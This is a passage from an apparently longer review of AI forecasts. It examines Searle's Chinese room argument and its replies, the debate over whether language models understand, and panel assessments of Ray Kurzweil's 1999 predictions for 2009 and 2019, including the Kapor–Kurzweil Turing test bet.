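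The experiment barely tests Dreyfus's claims about human thinking, because it measured whether interrogators could identify the machine, not how it worked. Dreyfus also mentioned in a footnote that intelligent behaviour might require a body, though he said he would not defend that view there. Typed conversations cannot test whether chess, carpentry or table tennis requires one. They do show that a program without a body can use everyday language well enough to pass for a person, at least for five minutes. Everyday language was his most striking example of what digital computers could not handle.

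## Searle's Chinese room and the predictions drawn from it

Dreyfus thought that digital computers would never cope with everyday language. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that even if a computer could cope with it perfectly, the computer would still understand nothing. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980), he aimed this argument at what he called strong AI, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and that its program explains how human minds work. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

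### The argument and its limits

Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger would say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about what happens in restaurants.

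Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out when others come in. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes, and he does not know that those coming in are stories and questions or that those he hands out are answers. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English equally well, but he understands those answers.

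The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, anyone who ran that program would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program, whatever program it is.
3. The man does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to understand Chinese.

Searle's argument does not depend on Chinese or on stories, so he drew the same conclusion about every kind of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* calls this the narrow conclusion, which is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but could not produce real understanding.

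Searle therefore set no limit on what a program can do. He assumed perfect performance, so an AI that passed every version of the Turing test would not affect his argument. He agreed that if a robot behaved like a human across a wide range of situations, people would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind. He thought they should give up this view only if they learned that a formal program produced the behaviour.

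Searle also made a claim about what does produce understanding. He took it as an empirical fact that brain processes cause intentionality, the philosophical term for the way a mental state can be about something, as a belief about rain is about rain. He inferred that any other mechanism that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and called this a trivial consequence. It is trivial only if "equal powers" means the power to produce intentionality by whatever means. Searle seems to have meant this, since he allowed that Martians might have minds made of different stuff and that people might build a thinking machine using other chemical principles. He left open which properties of the brain matter.

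### Three replies

Searle had tried his example on AI researchers, and he labelled their replies with the universities where he had heard them. The systems reply, from Berkeley, is that the man does not understand Chinese, but he is part of a larger system that does. That system also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Accepting this reply means rejecting the first step of the argument, because the understanding need not belong to whoever carries out the instructions.

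Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises everything and does all the work in his head, outside the room. The whole system is then inside the man. The man still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system does not understand it either.

That last inference is weak, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A modern computer can simulate an old games console, and the simulated console can crash while the computer keeps running, even though the console is only a process running on the computer. In the same way, a system that understands Chinese could exist inside a man who does not. Searle considered a version of this idea, in which the man contains an English subsystem and a Chinese one. He replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that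 the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with more is its performance, and that whether performance is enough was the point in dispute. He was right about that, but he had no independent evidence that the subsystem lacked understanding, because the man's own experience cannot settle the matter if the understanding is not his.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the major replies all dispute who or what in the room understands without defining understanding, so Searle can always answer that they have not found the real thing. The paper also argues that the rulebook would need general methods of calculation, because Chinese speakers can do sums, an interrogator could ask about any numbers, and no finite book could list every answer. This usefully corrects the picture of the room as an enormous phrasebook, but Searle had not relied on that picture. He allowed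 any program, and he thought a computer could do arithmetic with no idea that "4" means four. The objection persuades only readers who already accept that a sufficiently general ability amounts to understanding.

The robot reply, from Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that it can see, walk and hammer nails. Searle noted that its supporters concede that manipulating symbols is not enough, because they add causal connections with the outside world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms and legs, but he doesn't know this because he sees only symbols. A supporter of the systems reply can again answer that the man inside the robot is not the robot.

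Researchers at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered the brain-simulator reply, which imagines a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. They argued that if the machine does not understand Chinese, then neither does the speaker. Searle responded by imagining a man operating water pipes in place of the computer. The man looks up which valves to turn, each connection stands for a synapse, and the Chinese answer comes out at the other end after he has made the right turns. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. In his view the program was "simulating the wrong things about the brain", because it reproduced the pattern of the firings but not the power of real neurons to cause mental states.

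Searle compared simulated understanding to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. The comparison is convincing if understanding is like rain, but a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and if understanding is more like calculation, a good enough simulation of it would be real understanding. Searle's main reason for likening understanding to rain was that beliefs have content, while programs have only form. His critics think that the right program, suitably connected, would have content too.

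### How an argument about minds became three forecasts

Armstrong and colleagues accepted in their 2014 study that the thought experiment places no limit on what an AI can do, which makes it seem useless for prediction. They also noted that it rests on intuitions other philosophers do not share, and cited Daniel Dennett's description of it as an "intuition pump". They therefore drew predictions from the side arguments and intuitions around it. These included that symbolic AI would fail, that a project using brain-like components would have a better chance, and that philosophical progress on the gap between syntax (the rules for handling symbols) and semantics (what the symbols mean) may help people design better AIs.

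The prediction about philosophy comes from Searle's disagreement with John McCarthy, who had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought any theory that implied this was false. If he was right, knowing what a machine would need in order to have beliefs might help people build AI.

Part of the prediction about symbolic AI is that its supporters wrongly credit simple symbol-manipulating machines with understanding. Armstrong and colleagues' example was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program, which obeyed typed commands about coloured blocks. Its vocabulary included labels such as "red", "block" and "pick up", which mean something to the programmer, but the program would run just as well if every label were a nonsense word. Armstrong and colleagues read Searle as warning, in part, that suggestive labels do not give a program any grasp of the concepts.

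The prediction about brain-like components takes more steps to derive. Armstrong and colleagues imagined two teams racing to build an AI that passes the Turing test. One uses standard programming on a computer, and the other uses brain tissue or something like it. On Searle's view, the first team's machine will not understand anything, but the second team's may. This alone does not favour either team, because the test measures performance, which Searle held does not require understanding. So Armstrong and colleagues added a premise, which they called reasonable, that understanding is harder to simulate in a machine that lacks it. This premise makes the team using brain-like components more likely to win.

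The added premise is plausible for people, since someone who knows no Chinese would find it very hard to discuss a Chinese novel. It is much less plausible for machines, which have often performed well using methods no person would use, as Deep Blue did. An adding machine, for example, is far easier to build than a creature that understands arithmetic.

Searle's paper doesn't support the premise either. He wrote that for simulation "all you need is the right input and output" and a program that turns the input into the output. He also remarked that love and pain are neither harder nor easier for computers than cognition. He was describing what a simulation consists of, and a program fitting that description could still take centuries to write. The premise is therefore consistent with his argument, but Armstrong and colleagues added it themselves.

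### Whether the field's change of direction confirms anything

In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues scored the predictions about philosophy and symbolic AI as correct, and called the move away from symbolic AI "the proof of this". A few paragraphs earlier they had made a more careful and better claim, that the decline of symbolic AI cannot vindicate Searle's approach, though it supports his intuition that the early designers were missing something.

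The decline of symbolic AI has almost no bearing on whether philosophical progress helps designers. The prediction is also only that such progress *may* help, so no outcome could refute it. To confirm it, somebody would have to identify an advance in understanding the gap between syntax and semantics and show that it led to a better design. A possible candidate is the idea, developed in the 1950s by linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, that the words around a word reveal its meaning. This resembles the way language models learn to represent words, but the idea long predates Searle's paper, and Searle would presumably have said that facts about which words occur together are just more syntax.

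Philosophers have not closed the gap since then. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still "deeply divided" over whether a language model understands what it reads and writes. AI systems became much more capable in the meantime, so the progress Armstrong and colleagues had in mind was evidently not necessary for those gains. It might have helped, but the fate of symbolic AI doesn't show whether it would have.

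The prediction about symbolic AI combines two claims. Searle certainly believed that some researchers claimed too much for their programs. He quoted Newell and Simon as claiming that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as humans, though he added in a note that Schank was not committed to such claims. But researchers left symbolic AI because its programs performed poorly outside narrow tasks. Poor performance doesn't show that a program lacks understanding, and Searle wouldn't have accepted even perfect performance as proof that it had any.

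Searle predicted that symbolic AI "will not succeed" only if success means creating a machine that really understands. A change in which methods researchers favor could not confirm that prediction. He did not predict that symbolic AI would fail to produce a machine that performs well. His thought experiment begins with a successor to Schank's program whose answers are as good as a native speaker's.

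Searle's argument is also too broad for him to get credit for predicting the decline of symbolic AI. He wrote that nothing in it depended on the details of Schank's program, and that it would apply to SHRDLU, ELIZA and any Turing machine simulation of the human mind. That covers everything a digital computer can run, including the neural networks that replaced symbolic AI. A reader in 1980 who took the paper as a forecast that formal programs would perform poorly would have been right about symbolic AI and badly wrong about language models. Dreyfus's 1965 report is a better source for the prediction that symbolic AI would decline, because Dreyfus did claim that the programs would fail at everyday tasks and explained why.

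Searle would probably have agreed that Newell, Simon and McCarthy were wrong to attribute understanding to machines. He might have accepted the prediction about philosophy if a "better" AI meant one that truly understands, since he thought people could in principle build such a machine, but he would have had no reason to accept it if "better" meant more capable. A prediction can be extracted from an argument without the author's approval. But if he could reject the prediction without changing his argument, its success or failure is not evidence for or against that argument.

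### Brain-like components after language models

Armstrong and colleagues thought it too early to judge between the two teams. Since then, language models have passed a five-minute Turing test in Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment. These models are artificial neural networks. Engineers borrowed the basic idea for them from the brain, where many simple units influence one another through connections of varying strength. If that makes a network brain-like, the prediction came true, because networks succeeded where decades of handwritten rules had not.

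By Searle's own criteria, his argument applies to the networks. A language model is a formal program that runs on ordinary digital chips, and a patient enough person could carry it out with pencil and paper. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the experiment, needs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 405 billion parameters to produce a word or part of a word. At one operation a second, a person would take more than 25,000 years to write that much Chinese, and would not understand it.

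This calculation shows that the Chinese room applies to language models, but also that people can picture very little of what goes on in such a room. Searle's readers tend to imagine a man with a thick book, and their intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese may depend partly on that image. Searle would answer that the number of steps makes no difference in principle. He had already considered a program that simulates every synapse of a Chinese speaker, which is much closer to a brain than any language model, and had denied that it would understand.

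The language models' success therefore counts against the prediction, if "brain-like" is read in the only sense that connects the prediction with Searle. One of these models has passed at least the short version of the test, though it lacks everything he thought important about the brain, and no machine with brain-like components in his sense has passed. A looser reading of "brain-like" makes the prediction look better, but Searle's argument would not deserve the credit. On his view, a neural network understands no more than Schank's program did, so understanding cannot be why the network performed better.

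The comparison was not fair, because Armstrong and colleagues specified that everything else should be equal, and nobody has put comparable money and effort into building a talking machine from living neurons or another material with the relevant powers. Nobody knows which powers are relevant. Some of Searle's critics at Berkeley had predicted that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes intentionality requires. Searle did not object, except to say that this would trivialise strong AI by redefining it as anything that artificially produces cognition. He thought such a device possible, but he never said it would be the easiest way to pass the Turing test.

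The prediction adds a premise to Searle's argument, that engineers could not simulate understanding before building a machine that had it. If language models do not understand, that premise is wrong, at least for five minutes of typed conversation. If they do understand, Searle was wrong that running a program is never enough for understanding. A supporter of the prediction could still argue that longer and harder conversations will expose the difference, but would need a reason that Searle's paper does not give.

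### How philosophers voted in 2020

Armstrong and colleagues warned against accepting the Chinese room argument on Searle's authority, because other philosophers disagree with him. In autumn 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked philosophers whether the room understands. In its *Survey Results*, 67 per cent of the 1,031 respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that it does not, 18 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that it does, and 15 per cent gave some other answer. Most of those who saw the question had volunteered to answer more than the required number of questions, so philosophers with an interest in the topic may be overrepresented. The survey was also held two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

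A clear majority therefore shared Searle's verdict on the room, but they may not have accepted his argument. A philosopher who thinks that symbols get their meaning from contact with the world could say that the room does not understand but that a robot running the same kind of program might. The survey's other results suggest that many philosophers combine views in this way. A third of those who answered a question about consciousness accepted or leaned towards functionalism, the theory that a mental state depends on what it does in a system and not on what the system is made of. Functionalists have an obvious reason to allow that a room might understand Chinese if it does everything a Chinese speaker does, yet fewer than a fifth of respondents said that the room understands. Some functionalists presumably think that a room can give the right answers and still have the wrong internal organisation.

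PhilPapers also asked which groups have at least some conscious members. The AI systems of 2020 were included by 3 per cent of respondents. For future AI systems, 39 per cent included them and 27 per cent rejected including them. Consciousness is not the same as understanding, but these figures suggest that agreeing with Searle about the room does not amount to predicting that machines will never have minds, which Searle did not believe either.

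### The argument about language models

Recent critics of language models often start from Searle but rely on a different objection, the symbol-grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad published in 1990. Harnad compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that, on this view, symbols get their meaning from a connection with something else, such as perception or interaction with the physical or social world. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly argue that a language model's output cannot amount to understanding because it lacks grounding in experience of the world.

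Harnad's objection is close to the robot reply that Searle rejected. If grounding is what matters, a model that also learns from images or controls a robot may be on its way to understanding, but Searle would say that a camera only delivers more symbols. Many models now process pictures as well as text, which weakens Harnad's objection but not Searle's.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. They reject two responses. One is that a model can borrow its meanings from the people whose words it learned, much as someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms by using the word "elm". The other is that a word's meaning consists in its relations to other concepts, which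 a model might capture. They grant, however, that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output. Like Searle's conclusion, theirs does not concern how useful the machine is, so it would not help a company decide whether to use a language model.

Some philosophers turn instead to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who distrusted the idea of meaning as a thing inside the speaker's head. *Asymmetric Communication* cites two such accounts. Neither favours language models, even though the models use words competently and Wittgenstein's followers often explain meaning by use. Mallory uses Wittgenstein to explain how a model can use language coherently without understanding it as humans do. Bottazzi and colleagues argue that the models' fluency bewitches people, because statistical regularity takes the place of something that human communication needs.

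People who argue that machines can understand usually deny that human brains have a special ingredient. Against Searle's claim that understanding needs the causal powers of neurons, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* appeals to substrate independence, the view that a mind does not depend on the material that implements it. In a footnote to the 2014 study, one of its three authors suggested that humans, too, only manipulate symbols, but that evolution has selected those whose mental symbols correspond to things in the world. If so, training might produce the same correspondence in a language model. The comparison is weak because evolution killed animals that misjudged a cliff, whereas training corrects a model mainly for mispredicting text, and people disagree about how much of the world a system can recover from text alone.

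Part of the dispute may come from asking about understanding as a whole. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) narrows the question to the meaning of words and sentences, using the theories of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, and reaches a more nuanced view of what the models might be capable of. Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, which is how it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. One could therefore hold that a model captures something of how expressions relate to one another and still doubt that it refers to Venus at all.

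Unlike any of these positions, the octopus test predicts that a language model will fail at a particular task. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) lists the test among the reformulations of Searle's thought experiment. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who devised it in 2020, imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages without ever seeing what the words refer to, then cuts the cable and takes one person's place. Bender and Koller expected it to manage small talk but to have nothing useful to say when the other person reported a bear attack and asked how to make a weapon out of sticks.

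Language models now give sensible answers to requests like the one about the bear. Bender and Koller could reply that the models have read a great deal about bears and sticks, while the octopus had overheard only everyday chat. That is a fair point, but they also claimed more broadly that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that sceptics hold this view however large the system becomes. If good advice about the bear is no evidence that a model has learned meaning, bad advice would not have been good evidence against it, and the octopus test supports no more predictions about performance than the Chinese room does.

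## Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019, scored

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) needed much less reworking than Searle's paper before assessors could test it. It contains hundreds of statements about what would be true in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, which is enough to calculate a success rate. A volunteer panel judged 42 per cent of the statements for 2009 at least weakly true, while Kurzweil's own figure was 86 per cent.

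Kurzweil was an inventor and entrepreneur who had worked on speech recognition, text recognition and electronic trading, so Armstrong and colleagues counted him as an AI expert. They classified his forecasts as timelines and scenarios. He based the dates on two models, one a broad law about evolution and technology, the other a narrower extrapolation of trends in computing.

### Two models of acceleration

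Kurzweil's broad model is the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) wrote that people use the latest technology to build the next, so progress speeds up. Any single technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and then a levelling off. When one levels off, researchers look for a replacement, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced single transistors, so the combined curve keeps rising. Kurzweil traced the price-performance of computing back to the American census of 1890 and called its growth "doubly exponential", meaning that the doubling time keeps getting shorter. In the 1999 book he applied the same acceleration to the evolution of life, and a more general "Law of Time and Chaos" to the history of the universe.

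This law does badly on the counterfactual resiliency check. Armstrong and colleagues point out that meteor impacts or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of life by millions or billions of years. A second, worse Black Death could have ruined Europe before the Renaissance, and small isolated populations have lost technologies they once had. Anyone who believes the law fixes the pace of events has to reject much of what biologists and historians think they know. A literature search found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law.

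Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the law is almost certainly wrong and is best read as a literary device. Their check doesn't fully support that conclusion, since a meteor could delay evolution without preventing it from accelerating afterwards. But Kurzweil wanted to predict dates, which he couldn't do with a model that allows for delays of a million years.

The narrower model, which only projects existing trends in computing, passes the check as easily as Moore's law did. Computing was also Kurzweil's own field.

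Passing the check shows that a trend was robust in the past but doesn't guarantee that it will continue. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu argues that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored the mechanism behind it. For decades, smaller transistors had meant faster processors. By the time Kurzweil was forecasting doubly exponential growth, chip engineers expected this benefit to end soon, and Luu recalls that even undergraduate classes discussed its expected end.

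Kurzweil did worse when he applied his idea of accelerating progress outside computing. He wrote in 2001 that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. By Luu's figures, the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and growth had been roughly linear or slowing since 1950.

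### Nine assessors and 172 statements

Armstrong recruited assessors on Reddit and on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He described the exercise in two 2013 posts, both titled *Assessing Kurzweil*. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them submitted assessments.

He had split Kurzweil's text on 2009 into 172 statements. Each assessor received them in a different random order and worked down the list, so nobody could pick out the statements that looked easiest or silliest. One assessor, Olivia Schaefer, judged all 172, and everyone judged at least 10. The assessors marked each statement true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide.

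Armstrong told the assessors to count a statement as true if it was true by 2011, allowing two years' leeway because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of his ideas into a ten-year format. The assessors had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by words such as "routinely", and whether that reader could have profited from believing the statement. He told them not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. He also told them not to mark a statement down for being obvious, so "Computers will get faster" would have counted as true.

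The nine assessors made 531 assessments. They marked 146 true (27 per cent), 82 weakly true (15 per cent), 73 weakly false (14 per cent) and 172 false (32 per cent), and could not classify 58 (11 per cent). Although Schaefer contributed almost a third of the assessments, giving each assessor equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point.

Leaving out the 58 unclassifiable assessments raises the share marked true or weakly true from 42 to 48 per cent. This is fair to Kurzweil if the assessors lacked information. If his wording was too vague, leaving them out inflates his score, because a prediction that nobody can judge even afterwards was no use to a reader in 1999.

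A second group worked through Youtopia, a website where volunteers collected points for good works. These volunteers chose which statements to judge and could add a second opinion beside someone else's verdict, so they were not working blind. Their 204 assessments were much harsher, with 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Armstrong gave this group less weight because of its looser design. The two groups read the same statements under nearly the same instructions, so the 12-point gap between them suggests that the result depends a lot on who does the judging.

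Alex Knapp reached a similar conclusion in *Forbes*, where he found most of the 2009 predictions wrong, according to *The New Atlantis*. For example, Kurzweil predicted that accelerating returns from computing would have brought "continued economic expansion" by 2009, when much of the world was in recession.

### How Kurzweil reached 86 per cent

Kurzweil first claimed 102 correct predictions out of 108. In October 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions and found 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 per cent.

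A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested several explanations for the gap. Kurzweil may have written unclearly, or read his own vague wording more generously than strangers did. The assessors may not have known about the latest products, or Kurzweil may have overestimated how advanced and widespread those products were. He and Armstrong may also have divided the text into predictions differently. Another reader added that if three statements depend on a fourth and the fourth is wrong, Kurzweil might count one error where Armstrong's assessors would count four.

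The way the text was divided cannot account for most of the difference. Armstrong's list had 25 more statements than Kurzweil's. If all 25 were false and Kurzweil graded the rest correctly, his score would still be 127 out of 172, or 74 per cent. Timing cannot explain much either. Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within a year or two, and Armstrong had already allowed two years.

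Most of the gap must therefore come from how people interpreted the forecasts' wording and the facts, and Kurzweil's own explanations show that he interpreted both generously. He marked correct his forecast that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. One of his illustrations is a travel jacket with 18 pockets. He also marked as essentially correct his forecast that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on the desk and noted that a processor with several cores contains several computers.

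Some of Kurzweil's complaints about his critics were reasonable. He had said that people would mainly use portable computers, and in the third quarter of 2008 worldwide laptop sales overtook desktop sales for the first time, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. Critics also dismissed his forecast of telephones that translate speech, although a Spanish–English app for the iPhone went on sale in October 2009. An assessor who missed that launch could easily have marked the forecast false. However, he had written that such technology would be "commonly used", and a new app is weak evidence of that.

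He also had reasons to want a high score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he helped found Singularity University, which charged executives $15,000 for nine days of training on accelerating technologies, and observes that all his ventures depended on the credibility of his vision. But he is not the only forecaster to score himself generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Hines reports marking his team's forecasts from the 1990s as 66 per cent correct and 22 per cent essentially correct, a total slightly higher than Kurzweil's.

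Armstrong and colleagues thought the panel's 42 per cent was impressive and Kurzweil's self-assessment was poor. They inferred that he uses feedback badly, and that readers should trust his model of computing trends more than his judgement. His reports of his own success deserve little trust, but the panel's figure doesn't separate the model from the judgement, because most of the statements combine a trend in hardware with a guess about how people would use it.

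### The forecasts for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's forecasts for 2019, which he split into 105 statements. His call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, asked for the same five verdicts, again in random order. This time he allowed no leeway, and he told assessors to ignore the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned a total of 3,078 assessments, and 24 of them judged every statement.

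The table compares the results with those of the original nine assessors. The 2019 percentages come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, and the last row leaves out the undecided verdicts.

| Verdict | Forecasts for 2009 | Forecasts for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
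| False | 32% | 52% |
| True or weakly true, among decided verdicts | 48% | 26% |

The longer-range forecasts did much worse. "True" verdicts fell 15 points and "false" verdicts rose 20, while the middle categories hardly changed. If Kurzweil had been only slightly too early, more of the verdicts should have been "weakly false".

Part of the reason is a group of related statements about virtual reality. All 34 assessors agreed on only five statements, all of which they marked false. In these, Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and artificial touch so convincing that people would often prefer it to meeting in person. The basic technology did not arrive, so every statement that relied on it was false too. The two statements that scored best were about society. Kurzweil expected that a human underclass would still be an issue, and that people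 would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

Errors in a growth rate also compound. Suppose a forecaster in 1999 expects some quantity to double every year, but it doubles every 18 months. After ten years it will be a tenth of what he expected, and after twenty years a hundredth. The level he forecast for 2009 will arrive in 2014, and the one for 2019 will arrive in 2029.

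The lack of leeway made the test harder, but at least one of its effects was small. Kurzweil had forecast that most contact between teachers and students and most meetings would take place at a distance, and in 2020 the pandemic briefly made both true. Counting both as correct would have added about two percentage points to his score on the 105 statements. They would also have been lucky hits, because people had been able to meet online for years and had preferred not to. Trends in computing can be used to predict when something will become possible, but they are little help in predicting whether people will want it.

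Nobody on either panel counted how many statements came true late, but some clearly did. Kurzweil had forecast that a leading supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM planned a machine of that speed for 2012. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noted in 2020 that speech transcription and translation apps good enough for ordinary conversation had appeared only in the previous few years. The reader thought Kurzweil had consistently overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Computer chips still used silicon instead of the carbon nanotubes he had expected, but massively parallel neural networks were in wide use, as he had predicted in 1999, when few people would have believed it.

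Many of Kurzweil's predictions will stay true once they come true, so his score should keep rising. But predictions that come true late don't help people who relied on the dates. Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and that he had begun studying trends to get the timing of his own projects right.

### What 42 per cent is worth

The panel's 42 per cent means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were, because a forecaster can score 100 per cent by making only safe predictions. Among the people Luu graded, the economist Bryan Caplan had a perfect record, mostly because he takes the conservative side of other people's rash bets.

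Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the nine assessors marked the first claim false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil 50 per cent for a passage whose only interesting claim was wrong. Elsewhere he lost marks for being specific. He predicted that people would harvest unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. Volunteers were already lending their computers' spare time to scientific projects in 1999, so he could easily have been right if he had left out the comparison with the brain.

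Armstrong argued that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, since these were not yes-or-no questions. When a reader asked what the chance rate was, he replied that his claim was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to establish a rate. Another reader objected that chance was the wrong comparison, because anybody who knows that the Earth will stay in orbit can beat randomly generated predictions.

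Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed past long-range forecasts, proposes comparing a forecaster's results with the answers a sample of educated people gave to the same questions at the time, or with a mechanical extension of existing trends. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave the political experts he studied fixed sets of answers, so he knew how often a random guess would be right. Kurzweil's statements have no such sets, so that rate is unknown for them. He also attached no probabilities to them, which makes his accuracy harder to judge, because being right half the time is a good result for a forecaster who claimed to be 50 per cent sure but a bad one for a forecaster who claimed 90.

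Readers of Armstrong's posts tried to find a baseline after the fact. One proposed comparing Kurzweil with Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to be able to see the future psychically and published a book of dated predictions in 1998. His predictions included a new kind of storage replacing hard disks in 2008 and a cure for most cancers by the same year. Another reader had bought Kurzweil's book as a teenager and marked in the margins which predictions seemed right. Those notes would have been a more useful baseline because they recorded a non-expert's forecasts before anyone knew the results, but the reader wasn't sure of still having the book.

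Luu graded several futurists himself, so his scores can be roughly compared. He gave Kurzweil 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, whereas the programmer Steve Yegge, who wrote about an industry he knew well, scored 50 per cent. The 7 per cent comes from a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, not from the 172 statements. A grader who requires every part of a prediction to be right will also give a much lower score than a panel that gives credit sentence by sentence. Kurzweil's unremarkable position among the other futurists is more informative than the 7 per cent itself.

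The statements are not independent either. A forecaster who predicts a computer's speed for each of a thousand consecutive minutes will be either right about nearly all of them or wrong about nearly all. Many of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 are about small portable computers, and many of those for 2019 are about virtual reality. The panels were testing a few large ideas, so the percentages are less precise than 172 statements or 3,078 assessments might suggest.

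### The Turing test by 2029

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. He repeated it in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he also forecast in the book that machines would transform society around 2045, basing this largely on a projection of computer hardware.

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet against Kurzweil. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

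The rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), define a much harder test than Turing's five-minute one. Three judges exchange typed messages with one computer and three human strangers. Each judge spends two hours with each of the four, so a single trial involves 24 hours of conversation, and a session has at least three trials. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the humans. A committee with one member for each side and a neutral third chooses the judges and settles the details. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

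The ranking condition is stricter than it looks, because even a machine that imitated people so well that judges had to rank the candidates at random would meet it in only 9 out of 16 trials on average. The published rules do not state how many trials the machine has to pass, so the committee's decision on that point could settle the bet.

GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment does not meet these terms, because each game lasted only five minutes. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil did not accept that Eugene Goostman had won him the bet, and he expected a long period of dubious announcements that a machine had passed the test.

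Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have come to favour Kurzweil. In October 2025 they gave him an 85 per cent chance of winning the bet, in response to a question posed by Barnett (2020) in *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test*. That figure is hard to reconcile with the answers to another question on the site. Metaculus (2022) asked when an AI would first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test, and that month's central estimate was 10 May 2029. If half the probability lies after that date, the chance of success by the end of 2029 cannot be far above half. Different people answered the two questions, and those who answered the one about the bet may have thought its terms were easier to meet.

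If Kurzweil wins, it would be a striking success for a forecast he had made publicly by 2002, when he says his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. It would be weaker support for his reasoning, because he expected engineers to reach the goal by reverse-engineering the human brain, whereas language models learned from text. The growth in computing power that he projected did help make language models possible.

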